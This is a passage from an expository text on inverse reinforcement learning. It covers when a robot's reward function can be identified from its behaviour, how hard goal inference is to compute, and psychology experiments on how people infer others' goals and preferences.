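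Cao and colleagues calculate how much information about the reward is missing when an agent chooses at random in a way close to the noisy-rational model. If there are $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The agent's choice probabilities in each state have to sum to 1, so they give only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. In a yard of 25 squares with four moves from each, the observer has to find 100 rewards from 75 numbers, which leaves 25 free, one for each square. Cao and colleagues prove that these free numbers are the squares' values, the totals that the agent can expect from each square onwards. For any choice of values, exactly one reward function matches both those values and the agent's behaviour. So the observer can't tell whether the robot heads for a square because of the reward there or because of what it can reach next.

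She can narrow down the reward further if she knows that it depends only on where the robot is. Two squares are linked if the robot could move to either of them from the same square, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Cao and colleagues show that, if each move has only one possible outcome, one environment is enough to determine this kind of reward function, up to an added constant, exactly when all the squares are linked.

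A chessboard shows how this can fail. A robot that moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, always lands on the opposite colour. No square leads to both colours in one step, so no black square is linked to a white one. Adding $c$ to the reward on every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ on every white one would not change the robot's behaviour. If the robot can also stand still, it can reach both colours from the same square in one step, and the ambiguity disappears.

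### Which ambiguities lead to wrong predictions

An ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate reward function leads to the same answer to the observer's question. If she only wants to predict the robot's optimal actions in the yard where she watched it, nearly every ambiguity in the table is harmless. In a new yard, the scale of the rewards still doesn't matter for an optimal agent. Potentials don't matter either, as long as she applies them to the new steps and the discount factor stays the same.

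Two reward functions that divide reward differently among chance outcomes can lead to the same optimal action until the odds change. Suppose a robot can cross a wet slope, where it slips half the time, or go round at a cost of 1. One candidate reward function gives 0 for keeping its footing and −4 for slipping, while another gives −6 for keeping its footing and 2 for slipping. Crossing averages −2 under both, so the robot goes round, and no amount of observation with these odds would distinguish the candidates. Then its owner fits better tyres, and it slips only one time in ten. Crossing now averages −0.4 under the first candidate and −5.2 under the second, so the robot should cross under the first but still go round under the second.

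Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, then for any average reward one picks for that action, some reward function produces it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The result fails if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome. Most people would still reject a reward for slipping, but they would be relying on what they already think robots are for, since the behaviour is consistent with that reward.

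Potentials can also mislead an observer who records rewards by place and action instead of by step. In the example with the path and the bridge, she might record 3 for taking the path at the gate, −3 for going on from the path, −8 for going on from the bridge, and −6 for heading straight to the door. From these numbers she correctly predicts that the robot takes the direct route. Then the stream dries up, and going on from the path leads straight to the door. That route takes two moves, and the robot still goes direct. But her numbers give $3 - 3 = 0$ for the path and −6 for the direct route, so she expects the robot to take the path. If she had recalculated the added amount for the new step from path to door, she would have given that step −10, and the path would have totalled −7.

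Even adding the same constant to every reward can change which actions are optimal. In a task that never ends, it doesn't, because all courses of action gain equally. But suppose a robot's delivery task ends when it reaches the door, and each move earns a reward of −1. Adding 2 would make each move earn +1, so the robot would do best to wander about and never arrive.

### Watching several tasks

An observer who wrongly expected the robot to take the path can learn that her numbers, which fitted the first yard, don't fit the second. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that has the same reward function in two environments, or under two different discount factors. If the two cases differ enough in how actions affect what happens next, only one reward function fits both, up to an added constant, because the free values have to be consistent with behaviour in both cases.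 The cases differ enough if the equations linking them have only constant solutions. If the equations nearly allow other solutions, small errors in estimating the agent's choice probabilities will produce large errors in the reward.

This theorem requires an agent that randomises and an observer who knows its exact probabilities. Amin, Jiang and Singh study optimal agents instead in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their setup, a person acts and a machine observes, but the mathematics is the same with the roles reversed. The agent has a fixed reward function, and each task adds another reward that the observer knows. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. An observer who has worked out the agent's reward function up to a constant therefore knows everything about it that could affect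 her predictions.

If she can choose the tasks, she can narrow down the reward quickly. Suppose the robot's own reward for being at a certain spot is −0.3, but she knows only that it is between −1 and 1. She puts the robot there and lets it either stay or leave for a place with a reward of 0. She first adds nothing to the spot's reward, and the robot leaves, so its own reward is at most 0. She adds 0.5, and it stays, so the reward is at least −0.5. She adds 0.25 instead, and it leaves, so the reward is at most −0.25. Each task halves the interval, and after ten tasks it is about 0.002 wide. She can run the same search on every spot in the yard at once, so a bigger yard doesn't require more tasks.

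People who meet a robot in daily life don't usually choose its tasks. If the robot faces the same yard every morning, an observer will never identify its reward, but she will never be surprised by it either. Amin and colleagues show that when someone else chooses the tasks, even someone trying to make the observer's predictions fail, the number of serious surprises is limited. In their method, the observer keeps a region of possible reward weights and predicts from its centre. If the prediction is badly wrong, she sees the optimal behaviour and discards the part of the region that it contradicts, which shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion. With three weights between −1 and 1, and a loss of more than 0.1 counting as a surprise, their bound is about 100 surprises. They also prove that in the worst case the number of surprises must grow at least in proportion to the number of weights.

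### Why a perfect agent can reveal less

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an agent's mistakes can make its reward easier to infer, though they had expected the opposite. They measure how informative a policy is by the mutual information between the policy and the reward, which is how much knowing the policy reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward. They prove that in some environments an observer learns nothing about the reward from optimal behaviour but can determine it completely from noisy-rational behaviour.

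An agent's mistakes can show how much better one option is than another, which optimal actions don't. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two routes, and the left one is always better. An optimal robot goes left every time, whether the gap in reward is 1 point or 3. A noisy-rational robot with $\beta = 1$ goes left 73% of the time if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore estimate the gap from how often the robot goes left, although she will need a few dozen choices to tell 73% from 88% with any confidence.

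Systematic biases can also make the reward easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four. An observer who watched this driver had a log loss (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 from treating all four as equally likely. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and the observer's loss fell to 0.690. Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Given enough data, seven of them had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour did.

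The benefit depends on the observer knowing what kind of mistakes the agent makes. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a biased agent as noisy-rational, her inferences were sometimes worse than if she had kept her prior probabilities. In one grid, a short-sighted agent goes for a small reward nearby because the large one is beyond its planning horizon. An observer who thinks the agent has considered both concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than those who assumed the agent was noisy-rational. All of these agents were simulated, so the results concern how much information behaviour contains about rewards, not how well people can infer rewards from it.

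Training a robot to perform better can therefore make its reward harder for a person to infer. Noise helps only if it is in the robot's choices, not just in the observer's view of them.

### Separating reward from rationality

Chan and colleagues' observer does well when she knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. If she doesn't, she has to infer both that process and the rewards from the same observations. This problem arises even in the noisy-rational formula, because $\beta$ and the rewards appear in it only as a product. A robot that goes left 88% of the time could have a reward gap of 2 and a $\beta$ of 1, or a reward gap of 1 and a $\beta$ of 2.

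Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that one policy can fit very different reward functions. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. Suppose a robot always takes the shortest route to the door. It could be perfectly maximising a reward function that subtracts a point for every move, or perfectly minimising one that adds a point for every move. It could also be following a fixed habit that ignores reward, in which case its reward function could be anything.

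Observing the robot in more yards doesn't help, because the maximiser and the minimiser behave identically in every yard, and the habit can include a rule for each one. This ambiguity is therefore worse than those Amin and colleagues remove by varying the task.

Preferring the simplest pair that fits the policy doesn't reliably rule out strange explanations, such as a robot that always minimises its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The minimiser's program is the maximiser's with two signs changed, one in the planner and one in the reward function, so it is hardly any longer. The habit's program can run the true pair's program to get the policy, then define a planner that always outputs this policy and a reward of zero. This adds only a few lines, however simple the true pair is. Which of two such similar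 programs is shorter can depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a human being is likely to be more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

They conclude that an observer needs some assumption about how reward relates to behaviour that she can't get from the behaviour alone. Such assumptions are hard to state precisely for people, but the observer may have a good one for a robot, because she may know that its developers trained it to maximise reward until it stopped improving.

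If the observer knows that the agent is optimal, she knows its planner. She can rule out that the robot is minimising its reward or acting out of habit, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result no longer prevents her from finding the reward. But she still can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only in scale, by a potential, or in places the robot doesn't visit, and she can't rule out one that rewards the robot for whatever it does. Varying the tasks can then narrow these down, as in Amin and colleagues' work.

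Whether an action is optimal depends on everything the planner uses, including the discount factor and the robot's model of its surroundings. A robot that avoids a bridge because it wrongly believes the bridge is closed may be planning perfectly. An observer who doesn't know about the false belief will conclude that the robot loses points for crossing bridges.

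## How much computation does the inference take?

An observer can have enough observations to identify the reward function and still not find it, because the search takes too much calculation. Much of that calculation is planning. To judge whether a mud penalty of 3 explains a robot's detour, she has to work out what a robot with that penalty would do, and she has to repeat this for each penalty she considers.

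### One plan for every candidate

Suppose a robot's reward function has five weights, for mud, gravel, noise, slopes and closeness to people, and the observer considers ten values for each. That makes 100,000 ($10^5$) candidate reward functions. To score a candidate with the noisy-rational formula, she needs $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action in each state where she saw the robot act. Since $Q^*$ assumes that the robot acts optimally afterwards, she needs a complete plan for each candidate.

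A standard way to find $Q^*$ is to guess the value of every square, then repeatedly correct each guess using the values of the neighbouring squares. In a yard of 25 squares with four moves from each, one round of corrections takes 100 small calculations. If ten rounds are enough, each candidate takes 1,000 calculations, and all the candidates together take 100 million. A laptop could finish in seconds, while a person doing one calculation a second without stopping would need more than three years.

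More trips across the same yard add little work, because the plans already cover every square. If the mud moves, though, she needs 100,000 new plans. Planning also takes more computation as the robot's situation gets more complicated. If it has ten parcels to deliver, and its best move depends on which ones it has already delivered, there are $25 \times 2^{10} = 25{,}600$ states instead of 25.

The observer can sometimes avoid this work. In the first example, she could put a lower bound on the mud penalty just by comparing two routes. If she knows what the robot would do in every state, including those where she has never seen it, she can also use Ng and Russell's inequalities, which a computer can solve without trying the candidate reward functions one by one.

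### Hard problems with easy special cases

With ten weights instead of five, there are ten billion candidates. Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is mainly by how quickly the solving time grows with the size of the input. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares two rates of growth. If the time grows with the square of the input size, an input of size 50 might take 25 milliseconds and one of size 100 might take 100 milliseconds. If the time instead doubles each time the input grows by one, the same computer would take about 357 years for size 50 and $4 \times 10^{17}$ years for size 100.

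A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with a solution that is quick to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

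3SAT is a well-known NP-hard problem. It starts with a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most three true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. With 20 variables, there are 1,048,576 possible assignments.

Special cases of an NP-hard problem can still be easy. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time to solve it grows very quickly only with certain features of the input and slowly with everything else. Suppose the time is $2^k \times n$ steps, where $k$ is the number of goals an agent might have and $n$ is the size of the rest of the input. With 3 goals and an $n$ of 1,000, the problem takes 8,000 steps, and a much larger $n$ would still be manageable. With 50 goals, it takes more than $10^{15}$ steps even if $n$ is small.

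### Inferring several goals at once

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) formalized inverse planning as a model in which the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from its actions. In the experiments, people watched an agent move through a maze with three possible destinations. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) found that all three versions of this model were tractable. The versions give the agent a single goal, a goal that can change, or subgoals on the way to a larger goal.

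None of these versions allows an agent to have several goals at once. Blokpoel gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen. He finds a sour apple, puts it back and eats a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. With three levels of hunger and a yes or no for wanting something sweet, there are only six combinations, but each further goal multiplies that number.

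Blokpoel proved that inferring several goals at once is NP-hard by showing how to turn any 3SAT puzzle into a goal-inference problem. Each variable becomes a goal that the agent has or lacks, and each condition becomes an action that the agent takes only if the condition holds. Suppose a robot takes the back lane only if it minds mud, or doesn't mind noise, or doesn't mind slopes. An observer who sees it in the back lane knows that at least one of these is true, but not which. Its next action adds another condition, which may involve some of the same goals. Finding goals that explain all its actions means solving the puzzle.

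The difficulty comes from actions that depend on several goals together. The number of combinations alone doesn't make the problem hard. If each action depended on only one goal, she could work out the goals one at a time. Similarly, if each yard contained only one of the robot's five features, she could infer each weight separately, checking 50 levels instead of 100,000 combinations.

The proof also leaves out the computation needed for planning. In the model, the probability of each action under each combination of goals is given, but the observer in the yard had to compute 100,000 plans to find these probabilities.

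Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, asked which restrictions make the problem tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results:

| What is small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| The number of actions observed, the number of actions available and the number of goals | No |
| The number of actions observed, the number of actions available and the number of values each goal can take | No |
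| The number of goals and the number of values each goal can take | Yes |
| The number of values each goal can take and the doubt about the best explanation | Yes |

A goal's values are the different forms it can take, such as the three levels of hunger. The doubt is one minus the probability of the best explanation. In Blokpoel's illustration, the best explanation is that the son was a little hungry and wanted something sweet, which has a probability of 60%, so the doubt is 40%.

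The thesis concluded that inference is tractable when there are few goals, however many values each can take, but the later results also require each goal to have few possible values. Three goals give 8 combinations if each has two possible values, but a billion if each has 1,000. Observing fewer actions doesn't make the problem tractable, because a single action can depend on all the goals at once.

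If we treat each reward weight as a goal, the robot with five weights at ten levels has few goals with few values, so inferring its reward is tractable. A person would still need years to calculate it by brute force. Tractability means that the amount of computation stays manageable as the rest of the problem grows, but it can be too much for a person even when the rest of the problem is small.

### When the agent is also communicating

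Some actions are meant to tell the observer something. In *Intentional communication* (2011), van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues extended the goal-inference model to a sender and a receiver. The sender has instrumental goals, which are things she wants to get done, and communicative goals, which are things she wants the receiver to understand. For example, a driver at night may signal to another driver that his lights are off while trying to drive safely and stay on her route. The other driver has to work out what she is trying to say.

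The sender's and receiver's problems are both NP-hard. The receiver's problem becomes tractable if the sender has few instrumental goals and also either has few communicative goals or sends a signal with little ambiguity. A clear signal alone is not enough, because the receiver must still consider every combination of instrumental goals that might have led to the sender's actions.

The sender has to find actions that get the job done and also lead the receiver to the right conclusion. She can do this by simulating the receiver's inference for each sequence of actions she might take. The receiver's problem is tractable when there are few goals of both kinds, but the sender's is tractable only if the sequence of actions is also short. If she has four possible actions at each of six steps, she has to simulate the receiver for each of 4,096 sequences.

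When a person teaches a robot through her actions, she is the sender and the robot is the receiver. These results suggest that teaching can be harder than observing, because the teacher has to solve the observer's problem as part of her own.

### When the agent is still learning

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot play a game in which only the person knows the reward at the start. The robot's interpretation of her action depends on what she would have done under each possible reward, so the first method for solving the game searched over rules that assign her an action for each reward. With 5 actions and 10 possible rewards, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, such rules. The method also had to choose the robot's action, so if the robot has 5 actions too, there are 48,828,125 options at every step.

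Malik and colleagues removed these rules from the search by using the fact that the person sees the state and knows her own reward. Their algorithm searches over complete plans for the robot. Once a plan fixes the robot's responses, her best action under one reward no longer depends on what she would do under another, so the algorithm can find it separately for each reward. With 5 actions and 10 rewards, that takes 50 evaluations for each state and robot plan. They proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each planning step takes less computation by a factor of the number of rules, which is 9,765,625 here. The same method works if she makes noisy-rational mistakes, because it needs only the probability of each of her actions.

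The number of robot plans can still be huge. With 5 actions on each side, there are 5 one-step plans, 15,625 two-step plans and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ three-step plans, unless the algorithm discards inferior plans as it goes.

Malik and colleagues' method reduces the computation for an algorithm that plans for both players. The person still has to infer the robot's belief from its actions, because the robot lacks full information and acts on its belief about the reward. If a trained robot has one of ten possible reward functions, she has ten hypotheses to test. If the robot is still learning, she has to test the beliefs it might have. There are 92,378 possible beliefs over ten reward functions, even if she considers only probabilities that are multiples of 10%. To test each one, she has to work out how a robot with that belief would act, allowing for what it might learn later.

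If she knows enough about the robot to simulate it, doing so can take much less computation, with only ten numbers to update after each action. But a robot that expects her to teach interprets her actions using a solution to the whole game, so she would need that solution too.

### Does a hard problem mean that people can't solve it?

NP-hardness describes how the computation required grows with input size in the worst case. Most yards have few features, and people don't arrange them to encode logic puzzles. A proof about inverse planning also doesn't apply to people who use another method, such as guessing a robot's destination from the direction it is facing.

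Blokpoel, one of the researchers who proved these results, observes that people can often tell very quickly that someone has several goals. If they do this by inverse planning, everyday situations must be restricted in some way that makes the problem tractable, and the proofs suggest what the restriction might be. Van Rooij and colleagues derive the testable prediction that a receiver should understand a sender quickly if the sender has few instrumental goals and the signal has little ambiguity.

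This argument relies on people's success at inferring one another's goals. We don't know whether they also succeed with robots, so we can't assume the same restrictions hold there. Some of the restrictions may come from human culture. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to interpret, a process he calls mindshaping. Zeppi and Blokpoel compared its possible effects with the tractability results. Rituals may limit how many actions people perform, and shared conventions may make those actions less ambiguous. But they found no known form of mindshaping that limits the number of values a goal can take, and all the known tractable cases need that limit.

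A robot may lack even the restrictions that mindshaping provides. Someone who assumes that a robot in a kitchen is there for one of the usual human reasons will have few goals to consider, but the robot's actual goal may not be among them.

### Can people get by with approximations?

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that, for Bayesian models in general, finding a good explanation is hard, just as finding the best one is. It is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, even a low one. Many cognitive scientists hold that people need only a good explanation and could find it by trying a sample of the possibilities. Kwisthout and colleagues agree that people probably use quick and inexact methods, but not that this is enough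 to make the problem tractable.

Suppose a robot has 20 yes-or-no goals and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations fits its actions. An observer who tries combinations at random, without repeating any, will need about half a million attempts on average. A combination with 19 of the 20 goals right still doesn't fit the actions, so finding it may not help.

Sampling works much better when the observations guide the search. If each action depends mostly on one goal, an observer can start with a rough guess and improve it one goal at a time. But this assumption restricts the inputs, and exact inference is also tractable under suitable restrictions. Kwisthout and colleagues give the example of a model whose connections between goals and actions are not too entangled. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016), Kwisthout notes that researchers know less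 about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable.

A model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses the agent's actions to guide its search for possible goals. The researchers tested it on a game called Block Words, in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. The model proposes words related to what the person has already built, then drops those that would make the moves so far irrational. An observer who sees O, W, E and R in a stack might think of "power", "tower" and "flower" without considering every other word. The model predicted people's guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of words did, and it was about as accurate with a fraction of the computation. It also accounted for the mistakes people make when the early letters suggest a different word.

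This result is compatible with Kwisthout and colleagues' argument, because the letters in a half-built word are strong hints about the rest. A robot's reward weights may be harder to guess this way, because a detour may make someone think of mud but doesn't suggest a penalty of 3 rather than 4.

The observer can also reduce computation by planning less for each candidate reward function. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes an observer who assumes that the agent can do only a limited amount of planning. Most earlier models of this kind treat mistakes as random noise in the agent's actions. Suppose a robot goes four steps into a dead end, and each wrong step has a 10% chance under the noisy-rational formula. All four together have a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the observer will look for some reward in the dead end. But if the robot didn't plan far enough ahead to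 see the wall, that one mistake explains all four steps.

Simulating an agent takes less computation if the agent plans only a few steps ahead. With four moves available at each step, there are 256 possible sequences of four steps and 16,777,216 of twelve. But the observer has to repeat the simulation for every candidate reward function, and 100,000 candidates at 256 sequences each come to 25.6 million sequences. To keep the computation manageable, she would need to consider fewer candidates as well as shorter plans.

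Limited planning may describe people better than well-trained robots. A robot can act instantly on a policy that took millions of practice trips to learn, and that policy can account for consequences far in the future. An observer who thinks the robot plans only four moves ahead won't understand a detour whose benefit comes on the tenth, and may conclude that the robot's reward function penalizes something on the direct route.

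People may also depart from inverse planning without trying to approximate it. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, argues that it is a mistake to see the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality, on any reasonable understanding of approximation. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* proposes that when there are many ways to reach a goal, people's inferences are biased towards predictable plans. An observer with this bias could misread a robot that takes an efficient but unusual route, even with unlimited time to think.

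## How well do people infer the goals of other people?

People guess each other's goals all day, such as where a stranger is walking, without working through 100,000 plans. Psychologists study this ability by showing people short animations or simple choices and asking what the actor wants. Inverse planning predicts people's answers well. But most of these studies compare the answers with a model's predictions, and only a few check whether the answers are right.

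### Which letter is the alien heading for?

In the first of three experiments that Baker and colleagues reported in 2009, 16 people watched a dot cross a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C, and that aliens could pass through gaps in walls but not through the walls. When the animation paused partway, each participant picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it.

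Goal A was in the top right corner, goal B was in the bottom right, and a wall rose from the bottom edge between them and the start. When the wall was solid, people who saw an alien go around it couldn't yet tell whether the alien wanted A or B. When the wall had a gap and the alien still went around, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. As in the muddy yard, the evidence came from comparing the route taken with one that wasn't.

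Baker and colleagues compared people's answers with their three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| What the model assumes | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next route |
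|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is wherever the last step pointed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four trips by the same alien and then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. If its trips kept bending through the same square for no visible reason, people expected the next trip to do the same, but not if a wall explained the bend. The third test was the most demanding because people had to apply what they had inferred to a trip they hadn't seen.

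The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because in most clips the alien's last step already indicated its likely goal. Their predictions differed only in clips where the last step fit goals A and B equally well but the earlier path fit one better. In those clips, people's judgments were closer to the predictions of inverse planning. The third experiment distinguishes the rule from the model much more clearly.

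The version of inverse planning that fits best also changes between experiments. Baker and colleagues conclude that people think in terms of different kinds of goals in different contexts. That may be right, but a theory with three versions has more chances to fit the data. The theory also doesn't yet specify when people will switch between them.

People may also adjust how rational they think an actor is. The best-fitting $\beta$ for the model with changing goals fell from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, meaning that people treated the aliens' moves as noisier. This may be because the instructions for the second experiment added that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, or because judging the past was harder.

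### The truck that wasn't there

The aliens could always see their possible goals, so people didn't have to infer what the aliens believed. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) had people infer what an actor wanted and what he believed at the same time.

A student leaves his office to get lunch. He can see a Korean food truck in the near parking spot, but a building hides the far spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though no Mexican truck appears.

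This takes a joint inference, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each step costs the student 1 point, that going round the building adds 4 steps if he eats there and 8 if he has to come back, and that he likes Lebanese food least. Let $p$ be the probability he gives to finding the Mexican truck, and $d$ the number of points by which he prefers it to the Korean one. Looking is worth the walk if

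$$p(d-4) - 8(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad d \ge \frac{8}{p} - 4.$$

If he is 80% sure that the truck is there, he needs to prefer it by only 6 points, but if he is 50% sure, he needs to prefer it by 12. The walk is therefore consistent with either a mild preference and a confident belief or a strong preference and an uncertain belief.

Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Across 73 scenes, the model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desire and 0.78 for belief. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are reached 0.72 for desire and roughly zero for belief, since it can't account for a student walking towards a truck that isn't there.

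The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven types of scene, such as those in which the student went straight to the near truck, or looked and then came back. The model didn't predict the small differences between scenes of the same type. A formula that used only the direction of the student's movements predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, with a correlation of 0.77, but it did much worse on desires. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the original 78 scenes because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit the assumption that he was rational, so the results don't show what people infer when an actor does something that the model can't explain.

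A second experiment, with 176 people, tested the reverse inference. Participants learned that a man preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might each be closed. They then had to work out from his path which cart stood in which of three hidden places. The model's predictions again correlated with people's judgments at 0.91. People can evidently use someone's known preferences to learn about places they can't see, but this is a different skill from inferring the preferences.

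### How much does a choice reveal?

Some choices reveal more about a preference than others. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), participants ranked 47 choices that other people had made by how strongly each one suggested a preference for a particular item. Their rankings agreed with those of a model that infers preferences from choices, much as inverse planning infers goals from routes.

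To see how such a model ranks choices, suppose two possibilities are equally likely: a woman likes apples 2 points more than any other fruit, or she likes all fruit equally. She chooses by the noisy-rational formula with $\beta = 1$. If she takes an apple when the only alternative is a pear, the probability that she likes apples best rises to 64%. If she takes it from a bowl with four other kinds of fruit, it rises to 76%, because someone with no preference would pick the apple only one time in five.

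A person could also rank choices by their surface features, without thinking about how anyone decides. *Evaluating computational models of preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) compared this approach with the inverse model on an earlier set of judgements, which supported the inverse model.

Choices also depend on effort. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that from early childhood people expect others to choose the option with the largest reward after subtracting the effort it takes. On this account, people can also learn from seeing someone do nothing, because a person stays put when no option is worth the effort.

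Much of the evidence comes from children. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, but cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. Five-year-olds recognised that the puppet preferred crackers, which it had chosen when the effort was equal. They could not have worked this out just by counting its choices, because it chose the two snacks equally often.

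Children can also use known preferences to infer how hard an action is for someone. Five-year-olds met one puppet that preferred crackers to cookies and another that liked them equally. Both puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but the one that liked both foods equally had no reason to.

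Four-year-olds could tell that a puppet had been mistaken about a reward. Two puppets picked the same fruit, and one of them then said "yuck". The children identified that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruit before. Its choice had shown what it expected to like, which differed from what it actually liked.

An observer can't always separate costs from rewards. Someone who runs round a park every morning may dislike running but want to be fit, or may just enjoy running. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this assumption can't explain what someone does.

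This default removes much of the ambiguity in IRL. A person who holds it would never consider a reward function that rewards a robot for turning left at a particular gate. But the default is a belief about actors that their behaviour doesn't confirm. For example, a developer who uses potential shaping does reward a robot for intermediate steps. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people think others act, not how others do act. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is useful in everyday life even though it oversimplifies how objects behave.

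### Copying someone with different tastes

An observer who copies an actor will choose badly if the actor wants something different. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), 43 people watched two agents play three slot machines, which dispensed the same three foods with different probabilities. One agent had tastes similar to the participant's and the other did not, and participants learned both agents' tastes beforehand. They saw which machine an agent chose but never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials participants chose a machine themselves, knowing that they would have to eat the food from one of these choices.

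A participant who always copied the agent whose tastes differed from hers would end up with the food she liked least. She would do better to choose the opposite, so Collette and colleagues built an imitation model that could reverse the agent's choices. Another model, which they call inverse RL, used the agent's choices and known tastes to infer how often each machine gave each food. It explained almost every participant's behaviour better than the imitation model did.

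Participants' errors also suggest that they were not merely reversing the agent's choices. They chose their best machine about equally often whichever agent they had watched, but after watching the agent with different tastes, they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often. Collette and colleagues argue that reversing the agent's choices would have made participants choose the best machine less often and the worst one more often, with no change for the middle one.

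Participants did the task in a brain scanner. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds, activity rose with the value the agent could expect from its chosen machine, given its tastes. This pattern held for both agents. Collette and colleagues found no area where activity tracked what the agent's choice would have been worth to the participant. In part of the same region, the inverse RL model explained the activity better than the imitation model.

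The study is good evidence that people can distinguish someone else's tastes from their own. But participants already knew the agents' tastes and inferred what the machines contained, so the task is more like the one with the hidden food carts than the one with the muddy yard.

In *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024) hid the rewards from 17 people who steered a robot across a 7-by-5 grid on a foreign planet. Each square's appearance determined how much fuel the robot used to cross it, from 1 to 20 units, or marked it as a target. Participants didn't know the fuel amounts or what a target looked like, but they saw five optimal routes from different starting points. They then had to find the route to a target that used the least fuel, both on the same map and on a new map where each appearance meant the same amount of fuel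 as before.

Someone who copies would look in the five routes for a square with similar surroundings and make the same move. Someone who infers the costs would work out which kinds of squares the routes avoided and plan a new route. On both maps, participants made a smaller proportion of bad moves than a model that copied, and a model that used IRL generally matched their moves better. On the new maps, imitation explained only 19 of 224 routes better than IRL did.

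Of those 19 routes, 16 came from trials with more than seven features. People may resort to copying when there are too many costs to infer, as Ibs and colleagues had expected, but 16 routes are too few to be sure. Lage and colleagues (2019) saw much more copying in similar tasks. Ibs and colleagues suggest that their own participants may have avoided copying because it gave them no advantage.

This experiment comes closest to testing whether people can recover a reward function, and they did fairly well. They had unusually good evidence, since every route was optimal and an algorithm had selected each set of five routes to be as informative as possible for either IRL or imitation.

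### Do people expect too much planning?

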